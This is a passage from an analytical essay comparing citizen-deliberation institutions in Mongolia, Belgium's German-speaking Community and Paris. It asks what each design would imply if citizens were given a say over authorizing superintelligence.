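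Someone could dislike frequent amendments and still want this one. Someone else could support a larger parliament in principle but prefer to wait. The organisers could have separated these two groups by asking whether parliament should amend the constitution that year to add members. Without that answer, the results are compatible with the amendment but do not amount to a request for it.

Neither side is neutral. Zandanshatar, whose letters Stanford quotes, was the chairman of parliament at the time and a former visiting scholar at the centre. Fishkin praised Mongolia for "twice successfully using" the law to amend its constitution, but did not mention the August 2022 amendment in between. The omission is awkward because both Stanford pages say the law requires a poll before parliament considers any amendment. If they are right, the 2022 amendment was illegal. Odonkhuu was already a critic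 of the 2017 poll, but he favoured a larger parliament and a mixed system, so his complaint about how officials read the results works against changes he supported. On this point I find his account more persuasive.

### From 152 seats to 126

On 3 March 2023 the prime minister set up a working group, relying on Resolution No. 54 and the Council's recommendations. The group's draft of 14 April had eight clauses, which would have doubled parliament from 76 members to 152, filled half the seats by proportional representation, removed the requirement that a new party have the support of one per cent of voters, and made the Constitutional Court more independent.

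The argument for more members had grown stronger since August 2022, when an amendment passed without a poll removed the cap on ministers. A large part of parliament could then belong to the cabinet it was supposed to oversee, and each member already sat on two or three committees. Odonkhuu thought that enlarging parliament was the only remedy left. In this sense, the amendment that followed the 2023 poll repaired damage from the 2022 amendment.

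On 3 May the government submitted only the clauses on size and elections. The eight-year ban blocked any change to the party rule, which dated from 2019. Parliament had set aside the ban in August 2022, but only for clauses the Court had struck down. The prime minister said that the public had not discussed the clauses on the Court enough. Odonkhuu disagreed, noting that scholars had studied the Court at length and that the 2019 draft had included similar reforms.

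Parliament approved the bill at first reading on 5 May, and from 7 to 17 May members held meetings about it in their constituencies. More than 62,000 people took part, and 273 citizens and organisations and 65 state bodies also sent comments. On 18 May parliament reduced the number of seats to 126 in response. The leader of the opposition Democratic Party also wanted 126, because it would restore the 1992 ratio of one member for every 27,000 citizens. Many members reported that people at the meetings preferred district seats, which give sparsely populated areas a representative of their own. At the final reading on 31 May parliament accepted the Democratic Party's proposed split of the seats.

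| | Total seats | District seats | Proportional seats | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the amendment | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0% |
| Government bill, 3 May 2023 | 152 | 76 | 76 | 50% |
| Adopted, 31 May 2023 | 126 | 78 | 48 | 38% |

Sixty-six of the 68 members present voted in favour. The ruling party did not need the opposition's votes, but the prime minister had promised to withdraw the bill if the Democratic Party or other parties opposed it. No law required that promise, and it probably restrained the majority more than the polling law did.

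The number of seats and the split between district and proportional seats came from open meetings and party negotiation, after the randomly selected participants had finished deliberating. Open meetings reach far more people, but attendees select themselves. The members of parliament who ran these meetings also reported what they had heard, and they had an interest in the result because all of them had won their seats in districts. The organisers could have recalled some of the 795 participants to check whether they had in mind a parliament of 126 seats, with fewer than half of them proportional.

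Parliament was slower to act on the participants' request for the missing laws. It passed a new law on political parties in July 2023, and Stanford reports that this raised the quota for female candidates to 30 per cent for the 2024 election, which addresses another meaning of representation. But members submitted a bill to bring the law on the president into line with the constitution only on 4 December 2026, with 75 of them as sponsors, the public broadcaster МҮОНРТ (2026) reported in *УИХ-ын гишүүд Монгол Улсын Ерөнхийлөгчийн тухай хуулийн шинэчилсэн найруулгын төслийг өргөн мэдүүллээ*. A new law on the Constitutional Court was also unfinished. Монгол Улсын Их Хурал put the draft online for comment in February 2026 and had received remarks from one citizen by the middle of June.

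### The president's resignation and the debate of 2026

The constitution came up again on 17 November 2026, when President Ukhnaa Khurelsukh offered to resign over corruption allegations, which he denies. Parliament accepted two days later, with a little more than half a year left of his single six-year term. Xinhua's *Mongolian parliament committee backs president's resignation request* (2026) explains that the speaker exercises the president's powers until a successor takes office. Parliament has since set the election for 25 February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Mongolia sets Feb. 25 for snap presidential election* (2026).

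Khurelsukh called for constitutional reform before leaving office, according to Euronews' *Mongolia faces snap presidential vote as outgoing leader calls for constitutional reform* (2026). Dierkes (2026), however, thinks it unlikely that a substantive agenda lay behind the resignation and suspects some political calculation, in *Khurelsukh Resigns as President*. *The King of Resignation* (2026), a guest post on Mongolia Focus, notes that Khurelsukh had given up important posts three times before and returned to a higher one each time.

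As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have invoked the polling law in this debate. Whether it applies would depend on what reformers propose. The hardest test would be a presidential system, an idea that has come up repeatedly. Participants discussed it in 2017, and the Mongolian Embassy reported at the time that their discussions had shown it to be impossible.

Under the procedure law, neither the president nor the government may submit a draft that changes the president's powers, so the proposal would have to come from members of parliament. It would almost certainly alter Article 30(1), on the president as head of state, or Article 41(1), on the prime minister's leadership of the government. Both are on the list of provisions whose amendment requires a poll. The current official text no longer forbids amending either article, which removes the contradiction in parliament's older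 copy. A referendum would not avoid the poll, because a draft must meet all the same requirements before it goes to the voters.

However, the procedure law does not regulate revisions of the whole constitution, and it treats any draft that changes the constitution's basic structure, or at least 35 per cent of its articles, as such a revision. Supporters of a presidential system could argue that their draft is a new constitution and needs no poll under the procedure law. They would have a reason to argue this, since that law forbids amendments to several provisions on the government that a presidential system would probably have to change. The polling law's own requirement might still apply, but it refers to amending the constitution, and a lawyer could argue that this does not cover replacing it.

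## The permanent citizens' council of Belgium's German-speaking Community

In Mongolia, parliament decides when citizens deliberate about the constitution and what they discuss. In the German-speaking Community of Belgium, also called Ostbelgien, citizens have much of that control. Since 2019, a council of residents chosen by lottery has picked topics and handed them to citizens' assemblies. Politicians must respond publicly to the assemblies' recommendations but can reject all of them.

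Ostbelgien is a mostly rural area that passed from Germany to Belgium after the First World War. *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2022) puts its population at 77,185, spread over nine municipalities. Despite its size, it is a unit of the Belgian federation with its own parliament of 25 members, most of whom have another job. The parliament passes decrees on matters such as health and education. *Dekret*, a glossary entry from the Parliament of the German-speaking Community, explains that these decrees have the force of law in the Community's territory.

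In 2017 this parliament held a trial panel on childcare with twenty residents drawn by lot. Later that year the head of the government, Oliver Paasch, met the historian David Van Reybrouck, whose book *Against Elections* argues for using lotteries in political institutions. Van Reybrouck's organisation, G1000, brought together fourteen experts, who designed a permanent model over three days in July 2018 after consulting the leaders of all six parties. *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* (Niessen and Reuchamps 2019) gives the fullest account of these events. Niessen, Reuchamps and Chwalisz were all among the fourteen experts.

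Parliament passed the decree unanimously on 25 February 2019, although two parties had opposite objections to it. The Christian Democrats (CSP) thought it went too far and had planned to abstain. Vivant, an anti-establishment party, thought it did too little to make politicians act on the recommendations, but in its speech that day still called a permanent dialogue sensible in principle (Vivant Ostbelgien, 2019). Niessen and Reuchamps think opposing more participation would have been politically risky with an election three months away. They also find it paradoxical that politicians and experts designed the scheme without any demand or contribution from the public.

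### The council, the assemblies and the secretary

The Citizens' Council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have already sat in a citizens' assembly. Under the original decree they serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. They elect a president for six months at a time, alternating between a man and a woman.

The first Council needed a different membership because there were no former assembly members yet. It had the twelve residents from the general draw, six people from the 2017 childcare panel, and six party appointees, one for each group in parliament. The party appointees had to leave first, after the first assembly.

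The Council convenes assemblies of 25 to 50 residents, each on a single topic, and decides their dates, programme, moderators and experts. The assemblies write the policy recommendations, so the people who choose a topic don't deliberate on it. Any resident aged 16 or over can be drawn, including foreigners, but the decree excludes anyone who holds one of the many public offices it lists. The Council can also exclude someone with an unusually large personal interest in the topic. The drafters gave the example of a road-building company's manager in an assembly on roads.

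A permanent secretary employed by parliament organises the lottery and the meetings. Parliament's head clerk appoints the secretary, but the Council supervises the secretary's work and can give instructions.

Parliament's Bureau, where the parties run the chamber's business, must approve the Council's annual budget, which was €90,000 in 2019. Limiting this budget is probably the easiest way for a hostile majority to weaken the system without amending the decree, which requires assemblies but guarantees no funding for them.

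### From a proposal to an answer

Under the original decree, two Council members, a parliamentary group, the government or 100 residents could propose a topic. Each parliamentary group and the government could make up to three proposals a year. The topic must fall within the Community's powers, unless the Bureau approves an exception. The official call for topics, Bürgerdialog in Ostbelgien's *Themenaufruf*, adds that a topic should be a problem with several possible solutions, not an either/or or yes/no question. Whether to permit superintelligence is a yes/no question, so it would not meet this criterion.

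The Council chooses among the proposals and writes the question. It tries to reach consensus, and if it can't, it needs a two-thirds majority. The secretary then obtains names from the municipal population registers, and the Council sets quotas for gender, age, place of residence and social background. It can add other quotas if the topic calls for them.

The assembly also aims for consensus. If repeated attempts fail, it can adopt a recommendation by a four-fifths majority, provided four-fifths of its members are present. In an assembly of 25 with everyone present, a recommendation needs 20 votes, so six members can block it. Members who vote against a recommendation that passes can attach their reasons to it.

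A high threshold does little harm when an assembly only gives advice, because politicians can adopt a blocked proposal anyway. The threshold would matter a great deal for authorization, because a small minority could keep a ban in place if lifting it took four-fifths of the votes, or end the ban if keeping it took four-fifths.

The Bureau sends the recommendations to a parliamentary committee, which must hold three public sessions:

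1. Members of the assembly present their recommendations and discuss them with the committee and the responsible ministers.
2. The committee presents its written opinion, which states whether and how politicians should carry out each recommendation and gives separate reasons for each rejection. The assembly's members can respond.
3. Within a year of the second session, the committee reports on progress and discusses it with the assembly's members.

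Between the first two sessions, the committee and the ministers write the opinion in private. The constitutional lawyer Clarenne (2023) explains in *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* that the drafters wanted to protect politicians from outside pressure at this stage.

The duty to respond has gaps. The decree sets no deadline for the opinion and no penalty for failing to write one, and the one-year limit starts only at the second session. The Council monitors the recommendations the committee has agreed to carry out, but not those it has rejected. An assembly may write a recommendation as a draft decree, but nobody in parliament has to introduce it, whereas in Paris citizens can put a bill to a vote.

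### How the first topic fared

The Council first met on 16 September 2019 and invited the public to suggest topics. Residents submitted nearly thirty proposals and then had until 21 November to support up to three of them. At the end of November the Council chose care as the topic, and asked how to improve conditions for staff and the people they look after.

The assembly began in February 2020, but the pandemic interrupted it. It eventually made 14 recommendations, according to *The Ostbelgien Model* (2022), a policy brief from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. These included attracting more young people to the care professions, using new software to reduce paperwork and evaluating care homes more systematically. Its members presented them in parliament in early October 2020, and by mid-December parliament and the government had responded with a 30-page opinion. The full cycle,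 from the choice of topic to the final check on progress, can take close to two years.

*The Ostbelgien Model*, a case study by the British foundation Carnegie UK, attributes several policy changes to the dialogue, including two that concern care. The Community introduced funding to encourage young people to become nurses, and it gave residents' relatives a place on the boards of assisted-living facilities. The funding closely matches one of the assembly's recommendations, but it is harder to show that the assembly caused it, because the region's shortage of nurses already gave politicians reason to act.

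Some local people doubted that the exercise added much. *Annexe IV*, an appendix to a student thesis, collects anonymous comments from interviews and an online survey. One person thought officials were already working on everything the citizens might propose. Another warned that the Community has only limited powers over care, so the dialogue could raise hopes it could not fulfil. A third reported that politicians had first pressed the citizens for a quick result and later told them to take more time. According to another comment, the Council refused to let anyone else decide how long the dialogue should take. These anonymous remarks don't show how often politicians interfered, but a body that sets its own timetable can resist this kind of pressure.

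### The assemblies since 2019

The Council has convened seven assemblies:

1. Care (2020), with the 14 recommendations described above.
2. Inclusive education, one of the three topics that the Council had chosen by March 2022.
3. Affordable housing. The members handed over 45 proposals on 19 February 2022, as *45 ideas on the future of housing* (2022) reports. They dealt with social housing, young people, shared flats and rural areas, among other things. Carnegie UK lists easier access to low-income housing among the dialogue's results.
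4. Digital participation. Parliament discussed the recommendations at the sitting in which it amended the decree, about five years after the original vote.
5. Integration of immigrants. According to *You can never do enough for integration*, 28 participants met for five sessions. In the later debate, members of parliament said that much was already happening and that they could not carry out every recommendation exactly as written.
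6. Emotional skills in schools. The assembly's recommendations reached parliament on 19 November 2024. The third public session took place on 5 February 2026 and the plenary vote on 30 March, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss II*, a committee timeline.
7. Growing old in Ostbelgien. The assembly's recommendations date from 8 November 2025. A committee discussed them in January and February 2026, and assembly members heard the answers on 4 March, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss IV*, the record of that session.

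These dates suggest that politicians answer fairly quickly but that carrying out the recommendations takes longer. The first opinion came about ten weeks after the presentation in parliament, and the seventh assembly waited just under four months for an answer. The final vote on the sixth assembly's recommendations came more than 16 months after parliament received them.

The clearest policy change is a ban on smartphones in schools. According to Carnegie UK, a citizens' assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022 and a later group of citizens argued for a complete one, which took effect in 2025. A one-off assembly could not have returned to the subject. But many other governments have restricted phones in schools without citizens' assemblies, so Ostbelgien might well have done so without one.

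None of the main evaluations gives a figure for the share of recommendations that politicians have carried out, and such a figure would be difficult to interpret. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early assemblies often recommended things that already existed to some degree, or used wording too vague to turn into law. A government could count recommendations for existing measures as successes without doing anything, and could claim to have met the vague ones with almost any measure. The organisers now encourage citizens to explain their reasons more fully, so that legislators can pursue the underlying idea even when they cannot use the wording.

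### What the evaluations found

Most evaluators of the model were also involved in it. Niessen and Reuchamps helped design it and belong to the university team that has observed it from the start. Velghe and colleagues summarise that team's findings. Yves Dejaeghere, who co-wrote the Bertelsmann brief, was on the G1000 steering committee. These evaluators do describe problems, and their factual reports are probably reliable, but their general praise deserves more caution.

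Participation is the best-documented success. Niessen and Reuchamps put the average response rate for similar bodies at about 5 per cent, and the response to the 2019 letters was more than double that. In 2022 Bertelsmann still put the council's response rate at over 9 per cent. Clarenne notes, however, that educated and politically active people are usually overrepresented among those who accept.

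Clarenne also repeats Reuchamps's estimate that a resident has a 67 per cent chance of being drawn in a lifetime. This must refer to receiving a letter, because even three assemblies of 50 people every year would fill only 9,000 seats in sixty years, enough for about 12 per cent of today's population.

Public awareness is much weaker. Research in April 2020, when the first assembly had barely started, found that only half the population had heard of the dialogue. In the dialogue's fifth-anniversary year, Krickel, a reporter for the regional broadcaster BRF, wrote that it still seemed little known and that only about three dozen people had come to a public information event. Thomas Förster, then chair of the Council, had hoped for more but said that it was important to make a start.

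Low public awareness of an assembly matters less when it reports on nursing than it would if it were asked to consent to a dangerous technology. People who have never heard of an assembly are unlikely to feel that it decided on their behalf, however well its members reasoned.

Turnover in the Council was slow at first. To replace a third of its 24 members every six months, the Council needs 16 new members a year, all from past assemblies. An assembly may have as few as 25 members, so in a year with one small assembly, nearly two-thirds of its members might have to volunteer to serve again. The pandemic also made attendance harder. Velghe and colleagues nevertheless find that Council members have gradually learned to deliberate well.

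The Council has also become more involved in follow-up than the decree requires. Originally it was only supposed to receive reports from the secretary, but its representatives now meet ministers and committee chairs informally, and politicians invite them to sit in on committee meetings. This lets citizens correct a misreading of their recommendations early. In Mongolia, nobody was in a position to do so when officials took a wish for better representation as support for a larger parliament. But the Council's meetings with politicians depend on goodwill, and a less friendly government could legally stop holding them.

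Politicians generally speak well of the dialogue. BRF reported a debate on the integration assembly in which José Grommes of Paasch's party, ProDG, called the dialogue a serious democratic process but said it could not grant every wish. Mechtilde Neuens, a Socialist member who had once taken part in the dialogue, added that some recommendations take longer than the year allowed before the final session. She wanted the government to keep reporting on them after that. In *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, the secretary, Anna Stuers, says that citizens felt politicians took them seriously, and that committees explained their rejections in detail.

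The thesis respondents often complained that the dialogue duplicates existing channels. One argued that no extra body is needed in a community this small, where 200 to 250 people shape public life and all know each other. Others feared that it would sideline trade unions and professional associations. Supporters reply that assemblies can invite these groups as experts, and that a lottery reaches people who would never have joined them. The second reply is better, because close contact between politicians and the public mainly helps people who already have contacts.

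The seven topics are also rather modest. All concern social policy or education, partly because Ostbelgien has no power over defence or most taxes. Integration was the most divisive, and after that debate members of parliament from several parties agreed that citizens could handle sensitive subjects. But a decision on superintelligence would differ greatly from one on nurses' working conditions, because large companies and governments would spend heavily to influence it. Junius (2025), in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics*, warns that such bodies become more attractive targets for elite control as they become more important. Seven assemblies on local policy provide little evidence of how this model would withstand such pressure.

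### What parliament changed after five years

About five years after the original vote, parliament amended the decree with the support of every party, as Pesch, another BRF reporter, described.

| | Decree of 2019 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of assemblies | One to three a year | Five in each five-year parliamentary term |
| Proposals from residents | At least 100 signatures | No minimum |
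| Topics from parliament | The Council may ignore them | At least one must come from the Bureau |
| Council members' terms | 18 months | Tied to the cycle of assemblies |

The first two changes addressed practical problems. Staff and Council members had struggled to follow up on several assemblies at once, and residents had rarely managed to collect 100 signatures.

The third change gives politicians some influence over the agenda. In 2022 Bertelsmann listed citizens' complete control over topics as one of the model's three unique features, but citizens no longer have complete control. Parliament wanted to be able to ask for advice on its own priorities. Velghe and colleagues see some value in this, because citizens could be heard before politicians make up their minds, but they also say that parliament's influence needs watching. The Council can choose among three suggestions from the Bureau,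 so politicians cannot impose a particular topic, but they could still limit the choice to harmless topics.

The model has survived a change of government after the 2024 election. Velghe and colleagues attribute this to the decree, which makes the assemblies compulsory, and think the schemes in Brussels and Wallonia may be less secure. This supports the case for a legal mandate, but it was a mild test because every party had voted for both the decree and the amendment.

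### Why the citizens can only advise

The drafters believed that the Belgian constitution prevented them from giving the council binding power. Article 33 requires public powers to be exercised as the constitution lays down, and the constitution reserves lawmaking for parliaments and governments. Lawyers also read Article 42 as a ban on binding instructions to members of parliament. Clarenne concludes that a decree therefore cannot give unelected citizens a binding right to introduce, amend or vote on legislation.

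Even the duty to respond may be unconstitutional. The Council of State, which advises Belgian legislatures on draft laws, takes a strict view of public participation. In 1985 it objected even to non-binding votes of the whole population, because politicians would feel obliged to follow the result. Clarenne thinks this objection hardly applies to a citizens' assembly, because a sample cannot claim to speak for the nation and produces a set of proposals instead of a majority's answer to one question. But a body that answered yes or no to superintelligence in the public's name would come closer to what the Council of State objected to.

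In December 2020 the Council of State assessed a draft decree from Wallonia, modelled partly on Ostbelgien's. It concluded that the draft created no new way of exercising public power, because the citizens could make no real decisions and parliament had no duty to take up or debate their recommendations. Ostbelgien's decree doesn't let citizens make decisions either, but it obliges parliament to debate their recommendations and give reasons for its response. Clarenne regards it as an open question whether Ostbelgien's decree is constitutional. The best defence is that these duties take up little of parliament's time and don't change the procedure for making laws.

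The Council of State did not consider this question in 2019 because the sponsors introduced the decree as a proposal from members of parliament and avoided a referral. Clarenne cites Katrin Stangherlin, a lawyer on the expert group, who explained that the sponsors feared a destructive opinion would end the project.

The sponsors could have put parliament's duties into its own rules of procedure, as Brussels and Wallonia did for their mixed committees of citizens and politicians. That would have been legally safer, but the Council of State describes such a rule as an order that parliament gives to itself and can change. Such a rule would create no rights for citizens outside parliament. Ostbelgien also needed a decree because privacy law requires a legislative basis before the secretary can draw names from the population registers.

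Giving the council stronger powers could also narrow who is eligible to take part. The constitution in principle reserves political rights for Belgians. In 2022 the Council of State accepted that sitting on a federal citizens' panel is not a political right, because members have so little power. If members had real claims on parliament, this reasoning would probably exclude foreign residents, who can take part in Ostbelgien today. Clarenne finds that result excessive but cannot rule it out.

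Apart from the constitutional obstacle, many politicians did not want to share decisions. One politician in the student thesis had hoped for a second chamber chosen by lottery that could delay any bill while it prepared an opinion and could introduce its own bills, but the constitution did not allow it. Others insisted that elected members must make the final decision because voters chose them to do so. One interviewee added that parliament has to balance the whole budget, so money for care comes out of something else, while an assembly looks at one subject at a time. This is a good argument against letting assemblies decide spending, but a weaker one against letting them withhold a single permission, since withholding it commits nobody to spend anything.

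Clarenne recommends amending the constitution to give citizens' deliberation a secure basis. The federal chambers put Article 57, which Clarenne had proposed revising for this purpose, on their 2019 list of articles open to amendment, but the federal government left it off its own list. Belgium can amend only articles that appear on both lists.

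## The Paris Citizens' Assembly and its right to put a bill to the city council

A permanent assembly of 100 Paris residents can put one bill a year to the city council. The council has passed at least two, one in 2024 on homelessness and one in 2025 on residents' role in city decisions. This power is stronger than any in Ostbelgien, but city officials helped write the first bill line by line, and the right depends on rules that each newly elected council has to readopt.

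Residents proposed the assembly. In early 2019 President Emmanuel Macron invited towns and neighbourhoods across France to hold a "Great Debate". At the end of the Paris debates, the city brought together 30 people drawn by lot to discuss public participation, and they asked for a permanent assembly. The council agreed in principle in September 2019 and created the assembly on 14 October 2021. FIDE, a non-profit organisation that promotes civic lotteries, drew up the original design for the city, using Ostbelgien as its starting point. FIDE's *The "Assemblée Citoyenne de Paris" as an institutionalized model of deliberative democracy* describes this history and the design.

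### Who sits in the assembly and what it can do

For the first assembly, the city drew 10,000 names from the roughly 1.35 million people on the electoral rolls and picked members from those who were interested, according to *Paris*, an overview by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more public participation. The city also drew 16- to 18-year-olds from the holders of its Citizen Card, according to its progress report, *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (Ville de Paris, 2025). This method left out adults from outside the European Union, who cannot register to vote. Since 2023, 80 of the 100 seats have therefore gone to people on the electoral rolls, 15 to residents from outside the EU and five to 16- and 17-year-olds. The final draw also balances gender, age, education and district.

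Members serve for a year, which the city can extend by six months. The first group worked from November 2021 to March 2023, and the next two for about a year each. Members originally received €44 for each half-day. They look for consensus but can decide by majority vote, whereas an assembly in Ostbelgien needs a four-fifths majority.

The original design gave the assembly these powers:

- **A bill.** Once a year it can submit a *délibération*, the legal form in which a French city council takes its decisions. English accounts often call this a law, but it binds only the city and cannot change national legislation.
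- **A citizens' jury.** Once a year it can commission a separate group of 17 residents, also drawn by lot, to study a question for up to three months. The jury's recommendations form the basis of the bill.
- **An evaluation.** Once a year it can request a review of one area of city policy.
- **Questions and motions.** It can question the council on current affairs and propose a *vœu*, a motion that expresses a wish and has no legal effect.
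- **The participatory budget.** It chooses the annual theme of a programme that distributes about €100 million among projects across the city.

The assembly settles only the last of these alone, and that decision determines only what kind of project can compete for the money. The city also promised to respond in writing to everything the assembly and its juries produce, and to do so again a year later. Each political group on the council can publish its own reply alongside the city's. The assembly had modest support for a body with so many tasks. Its secretariat had one full-time employee, and the founding resolution set aside €50,000 for studies and expert advice, to be shared with a council of local associations.

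The city soon departed from the design. For the bills of 2024 and 2025, assembly members did the work themselves instead of handing it to a jury. This is simpler, but it means the same people choose a topic and deliberate on it, whereas Ostbelgien keeps those roles separate.

The other change was in how topics were chosen. FIDE describes the assembly as choosing the subject of the jury and therefore of the bill. But in June 2022 the first assembly adopted three working mandates proposed by the executive (the mayor and deputy mayors), according to the minutes in Ville de Paris (2023). Its members had first spent six months exploring themes they had ranked. The second assembly chose the subject of its bill from three that the executive offered, and the third from four. So the assembly has limited control over the subject of the bills it can put to the council, which is its strongest power.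 Citizens in Ostbelgien have more say over topics but less over what happens to the results. If citizens' consent to superintelligence depended on a procedure like Paris's, an executive could avoid asking for it by leaving the subject off the list.

### A right that each new council must renew

The assembly is based on two council texts. Conseil de Paris' *Délibération-cadre portant une nouvelle approche de la participation citoyenne* (2021), the founding resolution, creates the assembly and adopts its internal rules. The right to submit a bill also appears in Article 15 of the council's rules of procedure, which, as amended in October 2023, lets the assembly submit one bill a year "through" the deputy mayor for citizen participation.

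The citizens do not introduce the bill themselves. The 2025 bill, Assemblée citoyenne de Paris' *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens*, is officially a resolution "of the executive presented on behalf of" the assembly, and its explanatory statement closes with the mayor's title. The part of Article 15 that it quotes sets no deadline for the deputy mayor and does not specify what happens if the deputy mayor declines to pass a text on. The original design included a committee to hear disputes, with members from the assembly and every political group and four outside experts. Its job is to check whether everyone has followed the rules, so it cannot overturn a refusal if the rules allow one.

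The council can repeal either text by an ordinary majority. A new council could also end the right to a bill without repealing it, by leaving the sentence that grants it out of the new rules of procedure. Under French local government law, a newly elected council has six months to adopt its own rules, and the old ones apply only until it does, as Métropole du Grand Paris' *Règlement intérieur* (2022) notes in explaining the rules of the wider metropolitan council. The assembly would still exist under the founding resolution, but its bills would no longer have a guaranteed route to a vote.

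Chwalisz's *From Recommendations to Implementation* applies the usual argument for a legal basis to Paris. The argument holds for the founding resolution, which stays in force until somebody proposes to end it, and such a proposal would attract attention. The argument is much weaker for the rules of procedure. A similar arrangement for superintelligence would let each new legislature drop the citizens' role without an open vote to abolish it.

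### The homelessness bill of 2024

By the city's account, the first assembly did not use its right to propose a bill. Ville de Paris (2024) lists three motions that the council adopted in March 2023, on children's reading, energy renovation of homes and the rules for sharing the street. Mehr Demokratie, however, counts four motions and a bill. The second assembly produced the homelessness bill. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes the process, based on an interview with Elian Belon, the assembly's secretary general.

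1. In autumn 2023 the executive offered three subjects for a bill: policing, homelessness and advertising in public spaces. The members chose homelessness. Another group worked on making the city greener, a subject the members had picked freely, but its task was to write recommendations instead of a bill.
2. Forty members joined the homelessness group. They spent three to four months learning about the subject, then wrote an interim summary, discussed it with the mayor and officials, and asked for more site visits.
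3. They called witnesses and agreed on 43 recommendations.
4. In three drafting sessions, the citizens, politicians and civil servants went through the recommendations one at a time, asking what was possible and how soon. The 43 recommendations became 20 measures.
5. The group took the text to the full assembly, which discussed and amended it and then approved it unanimously.
6. Two members presented it to the council's committees and to the council, which adopted it on 10 July 2024.

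Besides the drafting sessions, the work involved 16 half-day workshops, four plenary sessions, seven visits and evidence from more than 30 witnesses. By then members received €50 per half-day. Opposition parties were invited to every plenary, so they knew the proposals well before the vote.

The city has more power over some of the measures than others. It is responsible for supporting young people who leave the child welfare system, and the assembly wanted this support to continue until they are 25 instead of 18, because many people who end up on the streets have been through that system. Other measures concerned social workers' working conditions, more social housing and a reception centre for people newly arrived in France. The bill also called for 3,000 more emergency housing places, but the national government is responsible for emergency housing, so the council could only promise to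 lobby. Voting for such a measure costs the city little, yet it counts toward the 20 adopted measures in the same way as one the city has to pay for.

The city had promised to review progress after a year, and it published the review on time, in July 2025, as Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025), a booklet on the second assembly's measures. The department that runs the assembly published the booklet, so the city is assessing its own work. DemocracyNext and Chwalisz both wrote before the review came out. Their accounts establish that the bill passed, but not whether more young people kept their support or whether any emergency places opened.

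### What joint drafting gained and what it may have cost

Chwalisz regards the three drafting sessions as the main innovation in Paris. Citizens' assemblies usually hand over a report and disperse. Officials then take months to reply, and civil servants may dilute or misunderstand the proposals when they start work on them. In Paris the citizens were in the room while the wording changed and could object. Chwalisz also says that the participants went from 43 recommendations to 20 by identifying what the city was already doing, combining proposals that worked better together and adapting others to existing services, rather than simply cutting.

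This is a good way to avoid the redundant and vague recommendations of Ostbelgien's early assemblies, since an afternoon with the responsible officials can fix both faults. Paris also compares well with France's climate convention, most of whose proposals the authorities rejected.

But the council's approval is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because the vote was unlikely to fail. The executive had already worked through the text with the citizens, and an executive normally has a majority on the council. A better test of the citizens' influence would be how far the 20 measures differed from the original 43 and from what the city would have done anyway, but neither account traces what became of each recommendation. Belon acknowledges that the participants discussed what to discard and that the talks were occasionally tense, and Chwalisz writes that some became heated and ran over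 time. Both accounts also come from insiders, since Belon ran the process and Chwalisz helped design the assembly and founded DemocracyNext.

By Chwalisz's own description, the final text needed consensus among citizens, politicians and civil servants. This limited what the bill could contain, because any of the three groups could block a proposal. A proposal can therefore be dropped in a drafting session without politicians having to reject it on the record, which somewhat weakens the right to force a vote.

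A supporter could reply that the citizens were free to refuse and that the full assembly approved the result unanimously. The vote is evidence against the idea that officials forced the text on them, but it is weaker evidence about what they gave up. People who have spent most of a year on a bill have good reason to prefer a reduced one to none, and 60 of the 100 members had not worked in the group.

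This was probably a sensible bargain for homelessness, because the city has to run the services and a measure won't house anyone if the city lacks the staff or legal power to carry it out. The bargain would look much worse for an authorization to build superintelligence. Officials who favoured development, perhaps advised by the companies concerned, could negotiate the conditions in private with the citizens whose independent judgement the law was meant to secure. The citizens could still use expert help to turn their conditions into legal language, but they would need the right to submit their own version if the talks broke down. The public would also need to see the original recommendations next to the final text, with a reason for each change.

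### The third assembly's plan for more participation

The third assembly started on 19 September 2024 and chose its subject from four options eight days later. The subject was how the city could create a continuous democracy, in which residents take part between elections as well as during them. The members thought this was the "mandate of all mandates", the one where people chosen by lottery had most to contribute.

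Forty-eight of them took part in the workshops, which Mehr Demokratie puts at 15 half-day sessions. Between October 2024 and March 2025 they heard 44 people. Sixteen were civil servants from the city, whose procedures the assembly was examining. The others were eleven people from associations or existing participatory bodies, seven academics, six representatives of other public authorities and four elected politicians.

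The bill's title promises "new powers to decide", but most of its 20 measures improve arrangements the city already had. The members explain that this was deliberate, since they wanted to remove obstacles to participation before inventing anything new. Among other things, they proposed that the city should:

- fill its youth council and its council of European residents by lottery, and pay the members;
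- report back on proposals from all its participatory bodies, as it does for the assembly;
- open its citywide votes to residents from outside the EU, and let residents suggest the questions;
- hold an annual week of events about participation, and try out votes in schools;
- encourage the districts, which it cannot compel, to set up citizens' assemblies of their own.

None of these measures transfers a final decision to citizens. The one on citywide votes comes closest, but the executive still chooses the question and only has to give reasons for its choice. The bill also makes the spending conditional on later funding decisions. The assembly could write any text it liked about residents' power, and it wrote one that left the executive's power almost intact. The members may have wanted that, and they may also have learned during the year what the executive would accept. An annex to the bill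 gives the citizens' own opinion, which makes it easier to compare what they wanted with what the council voted on. A second annex contains 16 proposals for the national government, including changes to voting methods, but the council did not need to vote on these.

The council adopted the 20 measures in 2025 and moved quickly on the one about district assemblies. The assembly had asked for a joint working group that autumn, followed by a framework resolution. The draft resolution (Ville de Paris, 2025) cites the assembly's measure as its origin. According to Mehr Demokratie, the council then set the terms on which districts can create assemblies, including regular draws to select members, a right to place matters on the political agenda and pay modelled on that of French jurors. The 11th district had adopted a charter for its own assembly in May 2025, before the bill, and members' pay was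 controversial there. A first review of all 20 measures was due in the summer of 2026.

### The new council of 2026

The municipal elections of March 2026 did not test whether the right to a bill survives when its political supporters lose power, because those supporters stayed in power. Emmanuel Grégoire succeeded Anne Hidalgo, a fellow Socialist, as mayor, according to Associated Press' *Emmanuel Grégoire becomes the new mayor of Paris* (2026). His list won 50.52 per cent in the second round on 22 March, and a week later the new council elected him mayor with 103 votes out of 163, according to Ville de Paris' *Emmanuel Grégoire officially elected mayor of Paris* (2026).

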